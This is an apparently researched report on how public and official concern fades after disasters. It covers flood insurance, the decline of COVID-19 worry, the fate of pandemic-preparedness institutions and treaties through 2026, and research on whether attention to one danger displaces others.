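Floods happen often enough for economists to track how people respond for years afterwards. Most American flood insurance comes from a government programme whose prices hardly change after a flood, so a rise in sales is a fairly good sign that people think the risk is greater (American Economic Association, 2016).

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared large floods across the United States with flood insurance records. The number of people with insurance jumped in the year after a flood, then steadily fell back to its earlier level. After nine years there was no sign that the flood still affected anyone's decision to insure, according to a summary published by LSE (2014). The pattern was the same for a community's first and second floods in the period.

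People who remembered the whole flood record would not behave like this. Suppose a town has flooded once in 50 years, so residents put the yearly chance at 2 per cent. If it floods again the next year, their estimate should rise to two in 51, or 3.9 per cent. After nine dry years it should be two in 60, or 3.3 per cent, so they should still be more worried than before the second flood. Someone who remembered only those nine years would be no more worried than before it. Gallagher found that the records best fitted a model in which people learn from floods and then forget them, or never knew about the earlier ones.

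Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as one that had. Insurance take-up there rose by a third as much as in the flooded communities. Since these people saw the damage on the news without suffering it, the increase suggests that near misses can change what people do, though much less than direct experience does.

Homeowners in Florida also dropped their insurance gradually after the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. David Eckles and colleagues studied policies there from 2002 to 2008. A few quiet years are poor evidence about a rare danger, but Eckles told PreventionWeb that people who get through a year without a loss decide they had overestimated the risk and buy less cover, and after another quiet year they buy less again.

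Precautions sometimes last. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the rise in flood insurance lasted for a decade or more just outside the official flood zone, but disappeared within three years inside it. Homeowners outside the zone may have learned something new about their risk, whereas those inside had known for years that their homes might flood. An increase that lasts only a few years may also partly reflect federal rules, which require people who accept some kinds of disaster aid to keep their insurance.

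### The half-life of worry about COVID-19

COVID-19 lasted much longer than a flood and affected nearly everyone, so one might expect people to stay worried for longer. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2024) lists the share of Americans who, in repeated polls, called the virus a major threat to the health of the US population. That share rose from 47 to 66 per cent within about nine days in March 2020 and peaked at 67 per cent that July. It did not fall below 47 per cent until between January and May 2022.

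One way to describe the decline is by its half-life, the time it takes for the share to halve. The share fell from 67 per cent in July 2020 to 20 per cent in February 2024, 43 months later. If it fell at a constant rate, the half-life was about 25 months. May 2022 was 22 months after the peak, so the predicted share for that month is 67 × 0.5^(22/25), or 36 per cent. The real figure was 41 per cent. The table compares the two at several dates, using Pew Research Center (2025) for the last one:

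| Survey | Called the virus a major threat | Predicted by a constant rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 67% | 67% |
| February 2021 | 63% | 55% |
| January 2022 | 57% | 40% |
| May 2022 | 41% | 36% |
| February 2024 | 20% | 20% |
| October 2024 | 21% | 16% |

The first and fifth predictions match the observed shares because those two points were used to set the rate. The others show that the decline was uneven. The share fell by only 10 points in the first 18 months, then by 16 points in less than four months as the first omicron wave passed, and by 21 points over the next 21 months. A half-life of 25 months is a useful summary of those years, but it would have been a poor forecast in 2021.

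By October 2024 the share had stopped falling, although at a constant rate of decline it would have reached 16 per cent. This suggests that it levels off at about a fifth of the population. Two readings eight months apart are weak evidence, and Pew had changed the wording in 2024 from "coronavirus outbreak" to "coronavirus today", which might have lowered both. But other survey questions show a similar pattern. The share of Americans at least somewhat concerned about needing hospital treatment for the virus fell from 53 per cent in November 2020 to 30 per cent in September 2022, then only to 27 per cent by February 2024. In February 2025 Gallup found that 21 per cent were worried about catching it, almost the same as a year earlier.

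Some of those who stayed worried probably had good reason. Pew Research Center's *Continued decline in share of U.S. adults with up-to-date vaccination* reports that in early 2024, 43 per cent of Black adults and 38 per cent of lower-income adults were still concerned about getting a serious case of COVID-19, compared with 20 per cent of white adults.

People who remembered 2020 clearly could reasonably have changed their answers, so the whole decline should not be read as forgetting. The question was about the threat at the time of the survey, and the virus had become less dangerous to most people. By 2024 nearly all Americans had some protection from vaccines, past infection or both, so fewer became severely ill, even though the virus was still spreading widely.

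Gallup's figures support this reading. Worry about catching the virus averaged 53 per cent between April and November 2020, dropped to 17 per cent in June 2021, after most adults had received a vaccine, and rose again as new variants spread. Forgetting alone can't explain that rise, so people seem to have been following the danger, at least roughly. This makes COVID-19 a less gloomy example than flood insurance, where people lost interest even though the river was as likely to flood as before.

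Answers also differed by party. In May 2022, 57 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans called the virus a major threat to public health. By February 2024 the figures were 28 and 12 per cent, according to The Hill's *Concern about COVID reaches record low across political spectrum*. The gap shrank from 37 to 16 points, mainly because concern fell overall, but Democrats were still more than twice as likely as Republicans to see a major threat.

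### Other diseases and the next pandemic

For people trying to prevent future pandemics, whether the public still fears the next virus matters more than whether it still fears the current one. In March 2020, 79 per cent of Americans called the spread of infectious disease a major threat to the country, 27 percentage points more than during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, according to a Pew survey reported by HSToday.

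Five years later this general worry had faded in most rich countries. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* found that 55 per cent of Germans saw infectious disease as a major threat in 2020, 49 per cent in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2025. Some of the decline is because the coronavirus became milder, since many Germans presumably had it in mind when they answered. But a milder coronavirus is not a reason to worry less about other diseases, so the German decline looks more like forgetting than the American one does.

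In 2025, a median of 53 per cent of people across 16 high-income countries called infectious disease a major threat, compared with 85 per cent across nine middle-income countries. People in the middle-income countries may live with more infectious disease in ordinary years, which would keep it on their minds. Despite the doubts of some experts in the Johns Hopkins interviews, these figures suggest that a campaign in poorer countries could at least start from a danger people already take seriously.

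Americans still expected another pandemic. In February 2025, 58 per cent told Gallup they worried there would be one in their lifetime, nearly three times as many as worried about catching COVID-19. In a YouGov poll, 70 per cent thought a widespread outbreak of a new disease was likely within ten years. A separate YouGov poll found that the share who wanted the country to do more to prepare rose from 35 per cent in June 2024 to 50 per cent around the pandemic's fifth anniversary.

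But most of this worry was mild. Only 16 per cent of Gallup's respondents were "very worried" about another pandemic, and none of these questions asked people to choose between preparing for one and paying for something else. Support might well weaken if they had to choose, as support for preventing extinction did in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues. Many people may also have thought the country had learned from COVID-19. In Pew's October 2024 survey, 40 per cent expected the country to handle a future health emergency better than it had handled COVID-19, and only 16 per cent expected it to do worse (Rudy, 2025, *5 years after COVID, Americans are split*).

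Democrats were also more worried about another pandemic (78 per cent) than independents (57 per cent) or Republicans (34 per cent). An advocate who relies on public concern will therefore find most of it among Democrats, and will have a harder time when Republicans are in power.

Democrats and Republicans have moved further apart in their views of pandemic preparedness. In January 2025, 27 per cent of each party thought the government was less prepared for a pandemic than it had been in 2020. By June 2026, the share was 67 per cent among Democrats and 14 per cent among Republicans (KFF, 2026). Among all adults, it rose from 26 to 40 per cent. President Trump's second term began between the two polls, and his administration made large changes to foreign aid and cut public health programmes. Democrats may have been reacting to those cuts or simply to the president, but the poll doesn't show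 which.

Some of what Americans learned during the pandemic has also faded. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) found that 57 per cent called childhood vaccines "very safe" in spring 2026, down from 70 per cent in 2022 and close to the 54 per cent recorded in 2019. Trust in the recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had also fallen over the previous year, from 77 to 50 per cent.

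In May 2026 authorities confirmed an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By July it was the third largest on record, with more than 2,000 cases and 750 deaths. A KFF poll in late June gave some idea of how closely Americans follow infectious disease when it is far away. In the poll, 39 per cent weren't sure whether the US government was doing enough to keep Ebola out of the country, and 42 per cent weren't sure whether it was doing enough to fight the outbreak in Africa.

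## What COVID-19 left behind in policy and institutions

Public interest in a danger can fade without much harm if governments have already passed laws, set budgets and hired staff to deal with it. By early 2024, only a fifth of Americans still called the coronavirus a major threat to public health. A laboratory network or a vaccine fund can keep working without public attention, as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

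People who work on pandemics call the usual pattern "panic and neglect". Governments spend heavily while an outbreak frightens them, let the programmes shrink once it is over, and start again when the next one arrives. In May 2026, Mike Ryan, who used to run the emergencies programme of the World Health Organization (WHO), said that health systems had often changed only in reaction to crises such as SARS, Ebola and COVID-19, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026).

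Spending falls after a crisis in Downs's account too, so a fall alone does not prove neglect. The level where spending settles is what matters. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on preparedness before an outbreak and $500 million at its height. If spending settles at $160 million, the panic has left something useful behind, much as Peters and Hogwood found for American federal bodies. If it returns to $100 million, the country has gained only what it built in the meantime, and any laboratories among those gains will not stay useful for long without staff.

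### After Ebola

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people and showed how slowly international bodies reacted. WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016. In 2017 governments and charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines that offer companies little profit. In 2018 WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), a group of politicians and experts who report on whether the world is ready for a health emergency.

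All three still existed when COVID-19 appeared, and CEPI was funding work on vaccines against it by late January 2020, so the period after Ebola was not one of complete neglect.

The American government fared worse. Barack Obama's administration left its successor a "playbook" for the early response to dangerous new diseases and prepared a presentation on the subject for Donald Trump's incoming team. Officials briefed the new administration on the playbook during Trump's first year, but it was "thrown onto a shelf", in Politico's words, according to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). A plan is easy to write and ignore, whereas CEPI had money and employees whose job was to use it.

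### New rules and new money

COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count, and 28 million by estimates of excess deaths. It produced more new institutions than Ebola had, though some are in much better condition than others:

| | Created or agreed | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO hub for spotting outbreaks | 2021 | Starting a new five-year strategy |
| Pandemic Fund | 2022 | Has awarded at least $885 million |
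| White House pandemic office | 2022 | Two staff |
| Amended International Health Regulations | 2024 | In force, but rejected by the United States |
| Pandemic Agreement | 2025 | Not yet open for signature |

The International Health Regulations are the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. The 2024 amendments let WHO's director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert. But *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new alert has no legal effects beyond those of the existing one, and that negotiators dropped a proposal to make the director-general's recommendations binding. The United States still rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying that they expanded WHO's role and that negotiators had written them without enough public input, according to CMM's *US Rejects Global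 Pandemic Preparedness Policy* (2025).

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank administers, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff in poorer countries. Before a 2022 meeting of the G20 group of large economies, WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including about $10.5 billion of new foreign aid. The fund's most recent published total for awards is $885 million, which would cover about one month of that aid.

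The pandemic also produced the "100 Days Mission", a plan to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of detecting a new threat. CEPI, which governments founded after Ebola, has adopted the target and now carries out the plan. Vaccines have still been slow to reach poor countries. The GPMB reports in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, and that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the ones that needed them. The two diseases are not strictly comparable, since mpox caused much less alarm in rich countries and few companies make a vaccine for it, but the mpox delay came after governments were supposed to have learned from COVID-19.

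Some countries did improve their own defences. Ethiopia's health minister, Mekdes Daba Feyssa, told the May 2026 meeting that COVID-19 had prompted large investments in laboratories, oxygen supplies and health workers, and that these had helped in later outbreaks. Ministers have an incentive to report such successes, but oxygen equipment is useful in any year, and a health ministry does not need a treaty to keep it running.

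### A treaty that nobody can sign

Countries decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO called it a historic moment for public health. No country can sign it yet because negotiators left the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", for later. The system should work roughly like this:

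1. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen sends samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and shares its genetic sequence.
2. Companies use the samples and the sequence to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
3. If a pandemic follows, companies in the system set aside part of their output for countries that need it. The Agreement aims for 20 per cent, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices.

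During COVID-19, developing countries shared samples and data and then had to wait for vaccines. They can bargain over a virus only until they share it, so they now want firm promises in advance. Companies and the governments that host them fear that a binding promise will commit them to giving away a product nobody has invented yet, while competitors outside the system keep all of theirs.

These fears explain why seemingly technical points have taken so long. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries, describes a round of talks in September. Delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and genetic databases could take part. A loosely run database could let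 companies download a genetic sequence without any obligation to supply vaccines in return. The delegates reached no consensus, though several told the network that their positions were getting closer and that they saw no reason to rush.

After negotiators missed one deadline, the World Health Assembly in May 2026 gave them until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if they finished early. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called progress "slow" after the September round of talks. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), published in Health Policy Watch that month, reported a similar concern from one of the Agreement's architects.

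The next round, in November, went better. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Countries then recommitted to May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), so a special session this year now looks very unlikely.

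If they keep to that date, the first signatures will come more than seven years after the first cases of COVID-19. The Agreement will take effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The Chernobyl conventions took only five months, but they committed governments to much less. The annex calls for rich countries to share vaccines when their own voters want them most, and negotiators probably could not have settled that in five months, even at the height of public alarm.

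### The declaration of September 2026

World leaders have also tried to keep pandemics on the agenda through the UN General Assembly, where they approved a political declaration at a special meeting in 2023. Medical Brief's *UN approves global accord on pandemic response* reports that Carolyn Reynolds of the Pandemic Action Network called pandemics an "existential threat to humanity", but that critics complained the text contained few real commitments beyond a promise to meet again in 2026.

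They met as planned on 25 September 2026. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that wars, disasters and AI had replaced pandemics as the dominant topics at the Assembly's yearly gathering. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told delegates that "sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened".

The new declaration was not binding either. A July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), said the world was "still insufficiently prepared" and supported stronger surveillance, laboratories and health systems. Diplomats had expected to adopt the final version by consensus at the meeting, but objections from the United States and a few other countries prevented consensus.

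The American representative's two reasons were that the text contained "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and that it referred to the unfinished talks on sharing pathogens. She did not say which ideologies, but the US government had earlier asked negotiators to remove mentions of equity, solidarity and universal access to sexual and reproductive health care, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US, EU reject UN General Assembly internation pandemic collaboration treaty*.

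The European Union wanted any transfer of technology to be voluntary and objected to language supporting "compulsory licensing", which lets a government authorise the production of a patented medicine without the owner's consent. IANS's *US, EU reject UN pandemic plan* (2026) reports that the EU also objected to outdated estimates of the shortfall in preparedness funding and to the lack of a worldwide system for tracking what countries spend on preparedness. In its own statement, the EU (2026) also praised much of the text, including its passages on national plans, early detection and vaccination.

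Several newspapers exaggerated when they reported that the EU had joined the United States in rejecting the declaration. Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, noted that the bloc had called itself "fully committed" to the declaration's main objective, which suggested it would not vote no. Italy objected more strongly than the rest of the bloc, arguing that recent changes to WHO's rules threatened national sovereignty.

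The Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) lists Argentina, Israel and the United States as the countries against, with New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. No EU country voted against or abstained, though 35 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

The UN's political declaration on pandemics is non-binding and would not by itself get anyone vaccinated. Its most practical feature may be a late change, reported in Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*, that has countries review progress after three years instead of five. The dispute over the declaration is still informative, because supporting it would have required almost nothing of governments and the United States chose not to.

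### Money and staff since the emergency ended

The United States was WHO's largest funder until it left in January 2026. Argentina also gave notice that it would leave. Other large donors, including Britain, have cut foreign aid overall. In its final report, published in May 2026, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board says development assistance is falling to levels not seen since 2009.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) concluded that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was ten years ago. It said that new programmes have improved some aspects of preparedness, but that political division, environmental damage and global travel have cancelled out the gains. Without those programmes, the world might now be in more danger. The board asked political leaders to create a permanent, independent body to track pandemic risk, complete the Pandemic Agreement, and provide reliable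 money for both preparation and the first days of a response. The new body would replace the GPMB, whose mandate ends this year.

The American government has nearly emptied the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the law requires it to have. Congress created the office in 2022, with support from both parties, to coordinate work across departments. Nikki Romanik, who helped to lead it, writes in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it grew to more than 20 experts and managed the domestic response to mpox and bird flu. Six were still there when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and all had gone by the end of June. The biosecurity director at the National Security Council resigned in July. A year later the office had two employees, compared with 15 in 2024 by the count that SEJ reproduces. Romanik's count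 is higher, perhaps because some of the experts were on loan from other departments.

Some of this loss is normal, since many White House staff leave when the presidency changes hands, but it is unusual that hardly anyone replaced them. The pandemic office is a more extreme version of Downs's example, the underfunded Office of Economic Opportunity. It is much harder for Congress to make a president hire people for an office than to order the president to have one.

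State and local health departments lost money too. In March 2025 the federal health department moved to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to them and other recipients, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. A judge blocked the cuts, at least temporarily, for the states that sued. Health departments had used such grants for testing and vaccination, and for laboratories and data systems that would be useful in the next outbreak. Labeling the money as pandemic aid made it easy to cancel, which is a drawback of paying for permanent needs out of an emergency budget.

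### Doubts about the size of the risk

Some researchers dispute that governments are neglecting pandemics. At REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that examines the case for preparedness spending, von Agris and colleagues argue that the sums requested rest on exaggerated estimates of both the danger and the benefits. WHO and the World Bank have called for $31 billion a year, about eight times what the world spends on malaria. They also argue that money spent watching for new viruses leaves poor countries with less for diseases that are already killing people.

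REPPARE makes three main criticisms of an expert panel that advises the G20 on pandemic funding. The panel says outbreaks are becoming more frequent, but REPPARE replies that scientists have become much better at detecting them. In the 1960s nobody had the genetic tests that distinguish a new virus from the many other causes of fever, so a small outbreak in a poor region could easily have gone unrecorded. One study the panel cites counts 72 non-influenza outbreaks between 1963 and 2019 that probably began in animals. These outbreaks killed 17,232 people, 15,771 of whom died from Ebola or the related Marburg virus.

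REPPARE also objects to an estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Most of that figure comes from rare, enormous disasters, including medieval plague, which can now be treated with antibiotics. Finally, REPPARE objects that the panel uses the economic losses of COVID-19 to estimate what future pandemics would cost, which assumes that governments would lock down again and that the proposed spending would prevent much of the damage.

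The Brownstone Institute, an American think tank known for opposing lockdowns, paid for this research. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but parts of it are sound. Spread over a century, the 28 million excess deaths from COVID-19 come to 280,000 a year, about a ninth of the 2.5 million estimate. The panel's claim that spending would return 300 times its cost also looks far too high. The panel wanted an additional $34 billion a year, and 300 times that is about $10 trillion. Suppose a pandemic costs governments $10 trillion and happens once in 50 years. Fifty years of the proposed spending would cost $1.7 trillion, and if it halved the damage, it would save $5 trillion. That is a return of about three to one, which would still make it a good investment.

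REPPARE is less convincing about catastrophes. The study with 17,232 deaths ends in 2019, and COVID-19's official death toll over the next few years was about 400 times as high. An average over quiet decades is very weak evidence about rare disasters. Antibiotics wouldn't stop a new virus, and past outbreaks are no guide to an engineered one. Many catastrophic-risk researchers could accept most of REPPARE's criticisms of the figures for natural outbreaks and still want more money spent on guarding against engineered ones.

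Governments may also be spending on the wrong things. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a commission that studied 20 countries' responses to COVID-19. The commission found that technical plans failed people who lived in crowded homes, could not afford to stop working or had no identity papers. Countries with universal health care, a social safety net and public trust, including South Korea, Finland and Bhutan, did better. Preparedness budgets cover little of this, so a country could become safer even while cutting its pandemic programmes, or gain less than it expected from expanding them.

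### Fading attention, backlash or budget cuts

Preparedness may be declining because governments have stopped thinking about pandemics, because voters and politicians resent the measures taken during the last one, or because money is short everywhere. The cause matters to researchers because a remedy for one may be useless against another.

Many officials believe that attention has faded. The EU told the World Health Assembly that the pandemic's "memory may be fading" (*WHA79*, 2026). Cullinan thinks other crises have made leaders less willing to prepare. If fading attention were the main reason programmes lapse, they should lapse quietly under governments of every kind, and a new outbreak should revive interest. The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a partial test. By September the Associated Press was calling it the fastest-growing in history, and countries still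 could not agree on a declaration. But it was far from Washington and Brussels, and an outbreak of bird flu in either city might have revived interest.

A backlash comes from people who remember the pandemic very well. The American and Argentine governments both cited the mishandling of COVID-19 among their reasons for leaving WHO. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm describes a Senate hearing with Anthony Fauci, a leading figure in the American response. The senators gave a good deal of attention to old decisions but hardly discussed the next pandemic, and that kind of attention does not prepare anyone for another virus. Osterholm wanted a bipartisan inquiry like the one that followed the attacks of September 2001, but the country has never held one for COVID-19.

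Even so, American opposition must come partly from a broader dislike of UN language and international bodies, not just from COVID-19. Devex's *Countries adopt political declaration on diseases despite US pushback* describes very similar objections to a 2025 UN declaration on non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes, which never led to lockdowns. The United States said that text promoted "destructive gender ideology", blocked consensus in September and lost a vote about three months later.

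General budget cuts are the simplest explanation for the fall in foreign aid, since donors have also cut programmes unrelated to pandemics. But budget cuts can't explain a vote against a declaration that costs nothing, and they are a poor explanation for leaving a small White House office unstaffed. None of the three explanations accounts for much of the delay to the Agreement's annex. Countries would have disagreed about who gets the vaccines however much attention they paid, although a frightened public might have pushed them to compromise sooner.

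The available evidence suggests that backlash and hostility to international bodies have caused most of the damage in the United States, while budget cuts and fading attention are more plausible causes in Europe. This judgement rests on a handful of public decisions, and better data could overturn it. Suppose a donor cuts all its foreign aid by 30 per cent. If its pandemic spending also falls by 30 per cent, general cuts are enough to explain the drop. If pandemic spending falls by 60 per cent while malaria spending falls by 30 per cent, something specific to pandemics must explain the larger cut.

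Timing would help separate fading attention from backlash. Fading attention should produce a gradual decline whichever party is in power, whereas a backlash should produce a sudden drop when opponents of lockdowns take office. American states would be a good place to test this, because there are fifty of them, with widely differing politics under the same federal government. Researchers could compare what each state spends on disease surveillance from its own budget with how unpopular its COVID-19 rules were, and check whether spending on, say, road safety changed in the same way. Politicians' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because "the pandemic is over" is a convenient explanation whatever their real motive.

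The answer would affect what researchers ask for. If money is the problem, moving preparedness into defence budgets as "biodefence" could protect it, and Sassmannshausen reports that some health officials want this. If attention is the problem, it makes sense to create permanent bodies with guaranteed funding while people are still frightened. Neither would help much against a government that wants to undo the response to the last pandemic, since a legal mandate has already failed to protect the White House office.

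Nobody can yet compare countries' spending on preparedness properly, because no worldwide system records it. The EU complained about this in September, and the Monitoring Board is closing before anyone has created such a system.

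## Whether attention to one danger spreads to others or displaces them

Many people who study catastrophic risk work on AI, nuclear war or volcanoes rather than pandemics. COVID-19 could still have drawn attention to the risks they study, because a society that has just lived through one rare disaster might take others more seriously. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), part of an annual series, expressed this hope when it said that the pandemic "highlights the need to better understand global risks".

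A crisis might instead draw attention away from other dangers. For example, a minister who is busy managing hospital beds may have no time to consider the risk from asteroids.

### Worry and attention

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber used the idea of a finite pool of worry to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Some evidence from recessions supports it. Climate Policy's *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) describes an analysis of answers from more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall in hard economic times, and a rise in unemployment could reduce it sharply in the short term.

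Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also tested a separate hypothesis, the finite pool of attention. Under this hypothesis, when people pay more attention to one threat, they pay less to others, regardless of whether their worry changes.

Suppose somebody rates their worry about climate change at 4 out of 5 and reads about it for ten minutes a day. Then a pandemic fills the news, and the reading falls to two minutes. If worry is finite, the rating should fall too, perhaps to 3, but if only attention is finite, the rating will stay at 4.

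### Surveys during the pandemic

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was. Answers to three did not change significantly, and answers to the fourth, about the respondent's own family, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. In June 2020, 55 per cent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 per cent chose COVID-19. When asked about the threat to the United Kingdom alone, almost equal shares chose each.

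Climate protests and the Australian wildfires also happened between the two surveys, but Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events raised concern enough to hide a fall. Very few respondents had taken part in the protests, and hearing about the events was not clearly linked to a change in how serious people thought the problem was.

A larger panel in Norway did find a slight fall in worry about climate change, mainly among people born before 1980. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, compared the answers of 7,998 people in January 2020 and January 2021. If the virus had caused the fall, the people most worried about infection should have lost the most worry about the climate. In a subsample of 2,065 they had not, and they tended to be a little more worried about climate change than others. This was a fairly weak test,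 since Norway had few cases and most people were not very worried about catching the virus.

An earlier poster by Sisco and colleagues, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, most of them from six cities in the United States, Italy and China between December 2019 and August 2020. As COVID-19 cases rose, Twitter users and journalists paid less attention to climate change and terrorism, but worry about both increased. People who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about the climate. Attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because lockdowns had made them part of the same crisis.

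*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics and colleagues, 2024) used national surveys from 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021, and people who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (2022) had found the same link in an autumn 2020 survey, especially among less educated people.

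Both European papers conclude that one fear reinforces the other, as Sisco and colleagues did when they wrote that "worry begets worry". The evidence for reinforcement is weaker than the evidence against a finite pool. People who worry about everything would give high answers to both questions even if neither fear affected the other. Sisco and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones, but a bad month might still make someone more anxious about several things at once.

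Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, also tested the idea, comparing surveys from January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion, with surveys from that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 EU countries and fell in none. Europe had a record hot summer in between, which may explain some of the rise. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, so the war may have displaced a little worry there. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) cites other research that found climate worry falls during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

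### Why the results can all be true

The British and Norwegian results are almost the same size, although they sound different. In the full Norwegian samples, average worry fell by 0.09 on a five-point scale, about as much as if one person in eleven had moved down one point. The largest fall in the British panel was 0.10. Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. Gregersen and colleagues note that worry about climate change reached a record high in Norway and several other countries in the second half of 2021, after their study had ended.

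The much larger difference is between worry and attention. Evensen and colleagues also counted the word "climate" in almost 124 million British tweets. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, measured how often American Facebook users shared links that mentioned climate change or global warming:

| Measure | Before the pandemic | During its first months |
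|---|---|---|
| British tweets containing "climate" | 0.145% | 0.064% |
| American Facebook links about climate change | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Average worry about climate change in Norway, out of 5 (January 2020 and January 2021) | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Attention to climate change fell by 56 per cent on Twitter and 80 per cent on Facebook, while worry hardly changed. The starting point may have been unusually high, because Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 had raised web searches for climate change to levels not seen in years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). But the Facebook figures are medians of daily shares, so a spike lasting a few days would have had little effect on them. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so an increase in posts about the virus did not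 fully explain the decline. Sharing rose again during record wildfires in autumn 2020, most of all in the western states, and then dropped back.

It is less clear why recessions reduce concern when the pandemic did not. Evensen and colleagues suggest that in the decade after the 2008 recession, climate change became a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, the results are less reassuring for other dangers, because climate change had decades of publicity and a large protest movement before COVID-19. Few people had settled opinions about engineered pathogens or volcanic winters, so worry about those might be easier to displace.

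### Competition for officials' time

Ministers have time to work on only a few dangers, however many they worry about, so the finite pool of attention is probably the better guide to what happens in government. Attention can also affect which policies the public supports. Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment in which people tended to favour policies on whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, climate change or COVID-19.

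The best evidence on officials comes from Germany. Knill and Steinebach (2022), in *What has happened and what has not happened*, sorted the proposals before the German parliament into 20 policy areas. They compared each area's share of proposals in 2020 and the first two months of 2021 with its average over the previous four years. Domestic commerce's share rose by 252 per cent, while immigration's fell by 70 per cent, technology's by 26 per cent and the environment's by 24 per cent.

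These figures exaggerate the upheaval, because shares also rise and fall in ordinary years. Knill and Steinebach found that only five of the 20 areas changed by more than their usual amount, and they single out commerce, immigration and culture. The environment's loss may therefore have had little to do with the virus. The count also leaves out decisions that never went through the federal parliament. Health gained no share during a health emergency because ministers made most of the rules by executive order.

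Policy areas did better when their supporters could connect them with the crisis. Of the 375 proposals, 85 cited the pandemic as a reason, and each of these was associated with a change in its area's share that was about seven percentage points higher. Supporters could easily make that connection for a change in insolvency law, but it was much harder for equal rights for same-sex couples. An asteroid specialist would have struggled to make it in 2020, when a biosecurity specialist would have had no trouble.

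Knill and Steinebach then looked at four earlier economic crises and found that, on average, neglected subjects did not catch up afterwards. Suppose an area normally produces ten proposals a year, and a crisis cuts this to five for two years. If the area then returns to ten, the ten missing proposals never appear. To make up for them, it would need to produce 15 a year for two years. Three areas that had lost ground did later take more than twice their usual share, but each needed large events of its own, as climate change did on Facebook when the wildfires began. Energy rose after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the environment rose in the 1980s when Germans became alarmed about dying forests, and foreign trade rose because of the collapse of the Soviet Union and the start of the European single market.

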